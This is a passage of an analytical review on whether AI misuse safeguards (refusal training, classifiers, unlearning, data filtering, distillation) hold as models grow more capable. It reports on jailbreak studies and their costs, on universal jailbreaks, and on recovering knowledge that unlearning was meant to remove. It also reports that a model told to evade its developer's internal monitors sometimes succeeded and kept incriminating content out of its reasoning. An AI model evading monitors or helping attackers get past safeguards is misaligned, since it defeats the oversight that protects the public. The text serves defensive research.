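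Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer, her term for the period between the first sign that the best models will have a dangerous ability and the point at which almost anyone can get a model that has it. During that time, governments and companies know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power grid and water system operators improve their security, and use the best available models to build defensive software. To defend against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Toner isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, and offers these as examples of the scale of effort she has in mind.

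Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Forecasters can spot a dangerous ability earlier, or developers can delay when it becomes widely available. She writes about access to models and doesn't discuss filtering or unlearning, but removal could cause this delay, especially if developers used it on open-weight models before releasing them.

The length of the delay depends on the pace of progress. If removal makes an attack k times as expensive, and the cost of the capability falls by a factor of r each year, an attacker with a fixed budget has to wait log k / log r years longer. For an attack made 100 times as expensive, the delay would be two years if costs fell tenfold a year, and one year if they fell a hundredfold. Very large increases in cost therefore produce fairly modest delays. The calculation assumes that the attacker has no alternative. The delay ends early if another developer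 releases an equally capable model without removing anything.

Toner doesn't claim the strategy will definitely work. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". A new technique might suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse. People have often adapted to new technology that gave bad actors more powerful tools, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves. Superhuman systems also make misuse harder to adapt to, because an attacker could use one to look for ways around each new defence. Defenders would have such systems too, perhaps sooner, but they would still have to install the recommended defences in hospitals and power stations.

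### Defences outside the model

Some critics think the model is mostly the wrong place to look for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually can't determine whether a request is dangerous, because the danger depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks someone to click on a link. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A developer who wanted a model never to write phishing emails would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

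They make the same argument about biology. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model could be sure of not helping only if it refused to help with any bioengineering. They also thought in 2024 that information about making pathogens was easy to find online, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing the cells and spreading the result. This would be less reassuring if a system could coach someone through the laboratory work. But most of that coaching would be ordinary biology, which supports their broader point.

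Narayanan and Kapoor were mainly criticising attempts to make models refuse, and their argument applies differently to removal. Removal doesn't require the model to judge anyone's intentions, so it doesn't matter that the model can't see the context. But legitimate users lose the capability along with the attackers, so removal is attractive for subjects that very few people need and unworkable for something like writing emails.

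Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks do their damage. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They think developers should still test what attackers could do with their models, mainly to give defenders early warning. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also see a possible advantage in closed models, because a provider can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which is easier than judging each one as it arrives. This makes the monitoring half of the GRAM reply more plausible.

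*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to any blanket rule. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that choosing between them takes skill. It differs from Narayanan and Kapoor mostly in emphasis, because they never claimed that work on models was useless.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay by the pair for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restricting access to capable models gains "at most a few months", because open-weight models follow so closely behind the best closed ones. If protection depends entirely on keeping a capability scarce, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could also undo that protection at once, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. Much of the essay is about how government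 controls harm liberty, which doesn't apply to a company that filters its own data, but the worry about relying on one barrier still applies.

Their main precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has been better than unaided humans for years, and anyone can download it, yet defenders made it a standard part of their work. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay admits that such transitions have been painful, and that teenagers could once take down major shopping sites. It also admits that governments have a poor record of investing in resilience, because this requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate. This is a problem for the view that delay is enough, since an extra year helps little if nobody uses it to prepare.

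### Where the positions part

The three positions give different answers to seven questions, most of which researchers can test at least in part.

| Question | Removal will fail | Removal strengthens with scale | Delay is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do refusals and classifiers hold as models improve? | No, because the knowledge is still there | Not alone, but they work better alongside removal | They help if they slow attackers or expose them |
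| Does unlearning erase knowledge? | Even perfect erasure wouldn't be enough | Current methods mostly hide it | Hiding it helps if recovery is costly |
| Does removal during pretraining get stronger with scale? | Only until models reason well enough | Yes, though the trend might reverse | It would help but isn't essential |
| Can a model work out what is missing? | A superhuman one can | Perhaps, with long reasoning that a provider could see | Probably, in time |
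| Can someone put the knowledge back? | Yes, above all with open weights | Yes, at a cost | Yes, so the time it takes is what counts |
| Can developers separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge? | Not without crippling the model | Well enough in some subjects | Partial separation may do |
| How much does removal reduce catastrophic misuse? | Little, once systems are superhuman | Substantially, with other safeguards | It depends on how defenders use the time |

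## Whether refusals and classifiers hold as models grow more capable

Refusal training and safeguard classifiers already keep most users from accessing a model's dangerous knowledge. If both became more reliable as models improved, developers would have little reason to remove the knowledge as well.

### How the safeguards work

To teach a model to refuse, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the weights to make those refusals more probable, much as pretraining made the actual next token more probable. They then usually reward the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

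Refusal training only scores what the model writes. A model that could explain how to make a virus deadlier but refuses scores as well as a model that lacks the knowledge, so the training doesn't push the knowledge out of the weights. Developers also want good answers to harmless questions that draw on the same biology.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has evidence that safeguards leave a model's dangerous knowledge almost intact. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. Using these, testers got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

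Safeguard classifiers add a second barrier by checking requests and answers from outside the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also mentions classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity, and a slower system that looks for misuse afterward. An attacker has to get past the refusals without setting off any of these. If the refusals and the classifiers each failed 10% of the time, independently, both would fail together 1% of the time. Real failures are probably somewhat correlated, since a disguise that works on the model may also work on the classifier.

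Classifiers protect a model only while its developer is serving it, because someone who downloads the weights can simply not run them.

### What greater capability changes

A more capable model is better at working out what a user really wants, which should make its refusals harder to get around. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies recalls that when he first got into the subject, people thought this might solve the problem, because slightly smarter models would understand the situation too well to be talked into a harmful answer.

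Attackers benefit from better models too, because they can use one model to devise attacks on another.

The knowledge that models are trained to withhold becomes more dangerous as they grow more capable. In 2022, models did much worse than people with biology PhDs on AISI's open-ended biology questions, but by 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than the PhD holders. AISI also found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In cybersecurity, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, and the best completed half of them two years later.

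Safeguards have to improve just to keep the risk constant as models grow more capable, because a successful attack can do more damage. If attacks on a new generation of models succeed half as often but each success does three times as much damage, the expected damage goes up by half.

### Robustness across model sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models did simple tasks, such as detecting spam emails. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

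Without safety training, larger models resisted attacks better only on some tasks. When the models judged film reviews, attacks worked almost every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on one with about 12 billion parameters. But on spam, one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size, and on a task about word lengths, size seemed to make no difference. When models with ordinary safety training had to refuse harmful requests, each larger model resisted attacks better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from the same safety examples.

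The study also tested adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model, train it on the attacks, and repeat. Five rounds cut the attacks' success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation.

The researchers compared the compute a defender used for adversarial training with the compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. For any one model, the attacker's compute grew roughly as a power of the defender's, with an exponent below 1. If the exponent were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would only double the amount the attacker needed. Attackers had this advantage at every model size tested, but it shrank as the models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it.

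Filtering spam is very different from handling questions about weapons. The result may apply better to safeguard classifiers, which do the same kind of job as the models in the study, than to refusals. The comparison also doesn't account for attackers sharing what they find, so many people may reuse an attack that only one person paid the computing costs to develop.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied the attacker's ability relative to the target's. They removed the refusals of 22 open models and used these models to attack 29 others, including closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of more than 600 pairs. The attacking models followed four procedures that imitate human testers and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version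 of the MMLU exam.

Better models were better attackers, with a correlation above 0.84 between exam score and average success. They were also harder targets, and success fell rapidly once the target's score passed the attacker's. The median trend fits a simple formula:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

Here a and t are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, written as fractions, and logit(p) means log(p/(1 − p)). When the scores are equal, the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 62%, as the strongest in the study did, would succeed about 5% of the time against a target that scores 85%.

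Panfilov and colleagues then applied the formula to a human tester, with an assumed score of 89.8%. The formula predicts that the human would succeed less than 1% of the time against a target scoring 99%. This is the best quantitative case that refusals will get stronger. Taken at face value, it suggests that unaided people will hardly ever jailbreak a superhuman system.

There are several reasons to doubt the forecast. An attacker can use an AI assistant, and the same study shows how much a capable one helps. The difficulty of an attack then depends on the gap between the target and the best model the attacker can get without refusals. AISI estimated in late 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, which may be too small a gap to protect anyone. Exam scores also can't exceed 100%, so they are a poor measure of differences between systems that all outperform human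 experts. Finally, the human in the forecast always uses the same four procedures, whereas real testers invent new ones and reuse whatever works.

Four early models in Meta's Llama series were much harder to break in the study than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which also made some of these models refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

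The trend was much weaker with human attackers. AISI and Gray Swan AI ran a public competition to attack models, and differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well the models resisted (R² = 0.097). Davies notes that more capable models tended to do slightly better, but he attributes most of the recent progress to companies' spending on defences. The two sets of results are compatible, because Panfilov and colleagues' attackers were weaker than the leading targets and used a fixed set of attacks, while the contestants could look for any weakness each developer had left.

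Defenders can also let a model use more computing to reason before it answers. Howe and colleagues and Panfilov and colleagues both cite an OpenAI result that this made models harder to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues add that attackers also do better with more computing, so the result doesn't settle which side would gain more as both scale up.

### The record of deployed models

AISI's tests show real progress in one narrow area, safeguards against biological misuse. It looked for a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI attributes the improvement to additional safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It expects that a novice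 would need far longer than its experts did.

However, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The improvement was also uneven. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Breaking new models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. The 40-fold gain comes from comparing two well-chosen data points, so it is weak evidence about the average model or about subjects other than biology.

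Tests from 2026 are similarly mixed. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, AISI spent six hours finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI updated its safeguards afterwards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

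FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured the difficulty of jailbreaking in money instead of time. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts on four recent models from leading companies to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

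| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 ($24 for cybersecurity alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; over $14,000 |

Capability can't easily explain such a large difference between models of the same generation, which supports Davies's view that investment matters most. FAR.AI also found that every weakness belonged to a known type with an existing defence. But the high figures are based on an attacker who puts in little effort and uses FAR.AI's own tools, which recombine known techniques, so they are less reassuring than they look. AISI's experts spend hours inventing new techniques, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

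The low figures also affect people who don't use those models. If Claude refuses an attacker, the attacker can try Grok, so the public's protection depends heavily on whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of chatbots' answers about biological weapons. According to Digital Trends, the Journal reported that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained potentially dangerous answers. The Journal also reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users began asking about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in summer 2025. Biology and terrorism experts who later read some of the conversations reportedly judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges.

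This is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude or ChatGPT's strongest model. Getting one dangerous answer is much easier than getting reliable help with every stage of a project, which building a weapon would require. But the Journal's account suggests that ordinary users, not only professional testers, received answers that the safeguards should have blocked. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

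OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has stronger safeguards than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but is also more dangerous. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques. But Astra is also the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A successful jailbreak of Astra would therefore help an attacker much more than a jailbreak of Sol.

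An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Attempts aren't really independent, and the outer layers (classifiers and account bans) matter so much because they would catch some of them.

### Closed models

The best-defended closed models have become much harder to attack, at least in the subjects their developers care most about. This has probably put reliable jailbreaks out of reach for many casual attackers, but it hasn't stopped experts. Davies says that his own team has responded to each improvement with more sophisticated attacks. None of the evidence shows that safeguards will keep improving without continued spending, or that they will improve faster than the danger grows.

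States may be harder to keep out than anyone else. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that over about nine months it had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models for work that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". The disclosure counts in favour of closed models, because Anthropic could see the activity and intervene, but it can't show how many attempts the company missed.

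The classifiers would have particular difficulty with a superhuman system. They have to check every request, so developers have a reason to keep them small and cheap to run, and a small classifier may be unable to interpret an exchange that the main model handles easily. AISI warns that a more capable system can therefore be easier to attack if its developer doesn't also improve the monitoring.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning already face a related problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over that reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was mainly worried about models acting against their developers' wishes, but someone who had jailbroken a model could give it the same instruction. This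 also weakens one argument for removal, since Rathi and Radford expected a filtered model to expose an attacker by reasoning at length about the missing subject.

### Open-weight models

Greater capability barely helps the defender when a model's weights are open. A superhuman model might recognise every harmful request, but its refusals depend on training that anyone with the weights can undo. As preparation for their experiment, Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from all 22 of their attacking models while preserving the models' general abilities. AISI also finds that basic techniques remove refusals cheaply. Developers can't repair a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded.

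AISI's testers broke open-weight models about as quickly as the worst-defended closed models, and much faster than the best-defended ones. Davies reports much less progress in defending open-weight models than closed ones. Open-weight models have had no equivalent of the 40-fold gain, and one seems unlikely as long as the safeguard is training the model to refuse.

The four-to-eight-month lag between closed and open models limits how long the closed models' safeguards can contain a given ability. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, attackers can use the ability without the refusals or classifiers, unless the open model's developer kept the dangerous knowledge out of the weights or managed to erase it. AISI mentions early evidence that removing harmful data before training can keep that knowledge out while preserving benign abilities, but considers it unclear how precise or effective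 the technique would be in practice.

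## Whether unlearning erases knowledge or hides it

Unlearning could protect an open-weight model in a way that refusal training can't, but only if it removes the knowledge from the weights instead of hiding it. In most tests of unlearned models, much of the knowledge was still there.

### How RMU works

The best-known method for unlearning dangerous knowledge is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 along with the WMDP benchmark. As a network reads a text, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU retrains the model so that, at one layer partway through the network, dangerous text produces meaningless activations while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. The later layers then receive little usable information about the dangerous text.

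The developer needs a forget set of text on the dangerous subject and a retain set of ordinary text. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, give the two terms that training minimises, which add up to:

L(θ) = E_f ‖M_θ(x) − c·u‖² + γ · E_r ‖M_θ(x) − M_θ₀(x)‖²

- θ stands for the model's current weights and θ₀ for its original weights.
- M_θ(x) is the list of activations that a text x produces at the chosen layer.
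- u is a list of random numbers, and c sets how large the random target is.
- ‖·‖² is the squared distance between two lists.
- E_f and E_r are averages over the forget set and the retain set.
- γ sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving ordinary behaviour.

The first term of the loss falls as the activations on dangerous text approach the random target, and the second rises if the activations on ordinary text drift from their original values. Neither term measures whether the knowledge is gone, so the loss could fall almost to zero while the facts of virology remained elsewhere in the network. Yoon and colleagues class such methods as obfuscation rather than strict unlearning, because they only make a model unreliable on certain inputs.

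RMU does well on WMDP, the usual benchmark. When Wang and colleagues applied RMU to a model with 14 billion parameters, the model's WMDP score fell from 75.7% to 30.6%, not far above guessing. Its score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, also fell, from 73.4% to 68.2%.

### Retraining an unlearned model

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained unlearned models a little further on related material that didn't contain the answers. Some of their experiments used TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, so a model can know about them only from its training. They made a model forget the facts about several of these authors. When asked for another book by one of them, it answered "Tensor Law" instead of "Le Petit Sultan". After further training on questions about a different book by the same author, it gave the right title again. Another model that had unlearned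 the name Hermione Granger produced it again after training on Harry Potter passages that never mentioned her.

When the unlearning had been light, more than 70% of attempts recovered the missing words. Deeper unlearning made recovery harder, and more retraining didn't always help. A developer who unlearned more deeply would therefore get more protection, but would probably do more damage to the rest of the model.

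Hu and colleagues then tested dangerous knowledge with 70 WMDP questions, removing the multiple-choice options and having GPT-4 score the written answers. The original model averaged 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered the average to between 1 and 1.67, but further training on general, public information raised the averages to between 5.08 and 5.2. Hu and colleagues concluded that current methods "simply suppress the model outputs".

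Deeb and Roger's test also suggests that unlearning hides knowledge rather than erasing it. The test retrains a model on some of a set of unrelated facts and checks whether it can recall the rest. They applied it to several methods, including RMU, and recovered knowledge that the models had appeared to lose. They also tried it on a model that they knew still held the facts. They had trained people's birthdays into some of its layers, then tried to unlearn the birthdays by changing only the other layers, and the test recovered them.

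Roger's post about this work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, includes a correction that affects much of the other evidence. Unlearning may look more reliable than it is when the model learned the tested facts in a separate stage after pretraining, as with TOFU. Deeb and Roger saw this in only one dataset, though consistently over several runs. Models learn most of their dangerous knowledge during pretraining, so if the pattern holds generally, TOFU results overstate how well unlearning works on that knowledge.

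RMU did badly in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which compared unlearning methods on four models and gave each attack the same retraining budget. Models treated with the methods that looked best before the attack tended to recover the most accuracy afterwards. On Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, RMU had reduced accuracy in the domain it was meant to remove to near chance, but retraining restored about 28 percentage points.

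All of these tests change the model's weights, so they are open to Feng and colleagues' objection that some evaluations teach the model what they claim to recover. This objection is serious for the WMDP experiment, because studying general biology might itself help a model answer a biology question. The invented book title is much harder to explain this way, because nothing about an author's other book implies it. The same is true of Deeb and Roger's unrelated facts.

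Retraining can also give misleading results by repairing general damage. In one of the exceptions that the TRIAGE paper describes, unlearning had broken the whole model, and retraining raised the score by partly repairing the model, not by specifically restoring the targeted knowledge. A higher score after retraining is therefore good evidence of hidden knowledge only if the unlearned model otherwise worked and the retraining material couldn't have supplied the answers.

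### Recovery without retraining

Some tests don't change the model's weights, or change them too little to teach the model much. The largest recent test of this kind is in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who used the TOFU benchmark and a model with 3 billion parameters.

In the first tests, which used ordinary questions, several unlearning methods nearly succeeded by TOFU's measure of forgetting, scoring above 0.91. Yoon and colleagues explain that this measure compares the probability a model gives to right and wrong answers, then checks whether the pattern matches that of a model retrained without the data on the forgotten authors.

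The researchers then used prompts designed to draw out the information. They had a second model score each response for leaked information and counted any score above 0.2 as a leak. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of responses leaked, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% without unlearning. The best method therefore prevented only about one leak in six.

The threshold of 0.2 looks low, and some of the leaks may be fragments or lucky guesses. The more often a model that had never seen these authors would also pass the threshold, the weaker the evidence from these figures. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) concludes only that appearing to forget something is different from resisting its recovery.

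The results varied a lot with the type of prompt. According to *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study, prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions worked best, succeeding 86.6% of the time on average. Multiple-choice prompts did worst, at 45% to 70%. WMDP's multiple-choice format may therefore be a poor test of what a model still knows.

Attempts in seven other languages produced only 33 leaks in 1,116 tests. This is surprising because Yoon and colleagues list changing the language among the tricks that often work. Perhaps a small model that learned the facts in English couldn't express them well in other languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that unlearning shifts a model's internal activity in much the same direction whatever the language. When the researchers reversed this shift, the model recovered some of what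 it had forgotten, even though they had worked out the direction from questions about other authors. If the facts had been gone, reversing a general shift shouldn't have restored them.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), an unlearned model gave nonsense when asked for people's postcodes and scored 100% for forgetting. The researchers still recovered 97% of the postcodes by examining the probabilities behind its answers. Guessing is an even less likely explanation for this result.

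Two Anthropic researchers have studied hidden knowledge of cybersecurity, a subject closer to the worry about misuse. Inc. Russia reports that they examined 23 unlearned models that seemed to have lost most of this knowledge on standard tests. Fourteen of them still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. The researchers partly restored the knowledge by adjusting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons, too small a change to teach a model much cybersecurity. Some of the unlearning had stopped the right answer from forming, and some had suppressed it in the last stages of processing. The study leaves open whether the other nine models had lost the knowledge or it was only better hidden, and it doesn't show that complete erasure is impossible.

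Even if an unlearning method worked, a developer would have trouble proving it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, finds no standard evaluation that reliably distinguishes suppression from real forgetting. The developer of an open-weight model also has to expect attackers who have the weights, know which unlearning method the developer used and adapt to it, but no standard benchmark tests models against such attackers.

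### Models that reason in writing

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and the working can also reveal knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Wang and colleagues applied RMU to two such models and had another model read the working. They counted the working as leaking knowledge if it brought in relevant facts, ruled out a wrong option or pointed towards the right answer.

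After RMU, the smaller model's answers were close to guesses, but about a fifth of its written reasoning still leaked the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. Two simple fixes barely helped. One told the model to skip its reasoning, and the other penalised words such as "wait" that mark a change of mind. RMU also damaged reasoning on unrelated subjects. Another common method, negative preference optimisation, reduced the larger model's score to zero on all three reasoning tests.

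Wang and colleagues then developed R²MU, which adds two terms to RMU's loss. One pushes the model's activations on its reasoning about dangerous text towards a random target, and the other keeps its activations steady on worked solutions to mathematics problems.

| Model | Reasoning that leaks | WMDP score | Average on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, original | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% |
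| After RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% |
| After R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% |
| 14 billion parameters, original | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% |
| After R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% |

Without the mathematics term, leaks were about as rare as with it, but the smaller model got every question on the reasoning tests wrong. Wang and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could undo R²MU with clever prompts or further training.

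Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, found that R²MU works largely by making the model incoherent. On at least 95% of questions about the forgotten subject, its reasoning turned into nonsense or repeated text and often never reached an answer. They tested it on invented authors, so the result might be different for biology. But Wang and colleagues had counted irrelevant reasoning as a success, so nonsense would have counted too.

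A developer might not mind gibberish in reply to a question about weapons, but R²MU also damaged the model's answers on other subjects. On a combined measure of usefulness that covered other invented authors, real authors and general facts, the model's score fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585. The protection for mathematics evidently did not extend to these subjects.

Maccoby and Wang's own method, REDaCT, avoids the damage by leaving the model unchanged. A small classifier checks each sentence of the model's reasoning. At the first leak, the system discards the rest and inserts a learned list of numbers that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. In their tests, no answer leaked, every reply to a direct question about the forgotten authors was a coherent refusal, and usefulness stayed above 0.77. Responses to questions about the forgotten authors took 5.9% longer.

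These are good results, but the knowledge is still in the weights. REDaCT therefore belongs with the safeguard classifiers, regardless of its label, and can protect only closed models.

### Distilling the model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, may have found a way to remove the hidden knowledge. Their first experiment shows why so much unlearning is shallow. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both Korean and English text.

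Unlearning can't do better than this when judged by behaviour. Yet when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle. Its weights still held something useful for Korean that didn't show in its outputs. A third network, which started with random weights and was trained to copy the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

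This suggested a two-step recipe. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then uses the result as the "teacher" for a fresh "student" network. This second step is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. At each position in a text, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising

Σ p(t) · log[p(t) / q(t)]

where p(t) is the teacher's probability for the next token t, q(t) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. The student learns only from these probabilities. If the teacher no longer produces good Korean, nothing in the training pushes the student's weights to encode Korean, and the hidden structure stays in the teacher.

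Distilled models relearned the removed abilities much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning. In some cases they relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The results depended on the teacher. When the aim was to forget multiplication and division, RMU produced a teacher that got only 62% of addition and subtraction problems right and still solved 6.8% of the forbidden ones. Another method produced a teacher that got 80% right and solved 1.3% of the forbidden ones, and its student resisted relearning better.

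Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's starting weights to

(1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the unlearned model to replace. With α at 0 the student starts as the unlearned model, and with α and β both at 1 it starts from scratch. More damage gives more protection but takes more distillation to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to judge all of it.

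That is still expensive, since the developer of a leading model would have to pay for most of a second pretraining run. Lee and colleagues counted training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run the teacher at each step. The method is much more attractive to a developer who already planned to distil the model, because they would only have to add the unlearning beforehand.

The evidence is also weaker for dangerous knowledge than for Korean. On WMDP, UNDO made a 2-billion-parameter model more resistant to relearning, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off between resistance and MMLU performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data, compared with 20% to 35% in the other experiments. This is plausible, but only a larger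 experiment can confirm it. Korean is also much easier to distinguish from English than dangerous biology is from the rest of biology.

### What a stronger model would change

The models in these tests are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, but the failures probably carry over to them. If RMU can't erase facts from a small network, nothing in its loss function suggests that it would erase them from a large one.

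Hidden knowledge may also matter more in a stronger model. A superhuman system might be able to work out the rest of a procedure from a fragment that would be of little use to a weaker model. It would also be better at approaching a subject indirectly, in terms unlike anything in the forget set, so it might not trigger the scrambled activations.

Wang and colleagues' results point weakly in the same direction. After RMU, the larger model leaked in 31% of its reasoning and the smaller one in 20%. The larger model also lost about 17 percentage points on the reasoning tests, while the smaller lost about 3. These are only two models, from different families, so the difference may have little to do with size. But if it is a trend, unlearning will protect less and damage reasoning more as models improve.

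Distillation has better prospects, because a student that never received the hidden knowledge has none to recover, however capable it is. The teacher is the harder problem. It has to keep the dangerous knowledge out of everything it outputs during distillation, including text on related subjects where a very capable teacher might use that knowledge. Since unlearning can at best match perfect filtering, the value of distillation in a superhuman system depends on how well filtering works as models grow.

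## Whether removal during pretraining gets stronger with scale

The claim that removal gets stronger with scale rests mainly on two sets of experiments from 2026, one on filtering out medical text and one on GRAM. In both, the gap between models trained with and without removal widened with model size. This is only partly reassuring, because models with removal can fall further behind and still get better at the removed capability as they grow.

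### Filtering out medicine

Rathi and Radford couldn't study dangerous knowledge directly, because the models they could afford to train were too weak to have much of it, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge, including symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology, while keeping everything else, including the rest of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

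Most earlier work dropped whole documents, which is a crude way to remove a subject. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of pages as medical, but by their token-level labels, only about half the tokens on those pages were medical. Document filtering also misses a lot, because about 77% of all pages contained some medical tokens. One of their examples is an article about hydroponic farming that briefly mentions E. coli and salmonella.

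Their alternative, token filtering, targets only the medical words and phrases. They tried two versions. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces those tokens.

Either version needs a label for every token. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 medical features in an open Google model and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the labels to neighbouring tokens, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter". This process was too slow for the full training set, so they trained a small classifier to predict the labels.

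Token filtering was more precise than document filtering. In models with 521 million parameters, when both methods reduced medical capability equally, token filtering reduced biology capability less.

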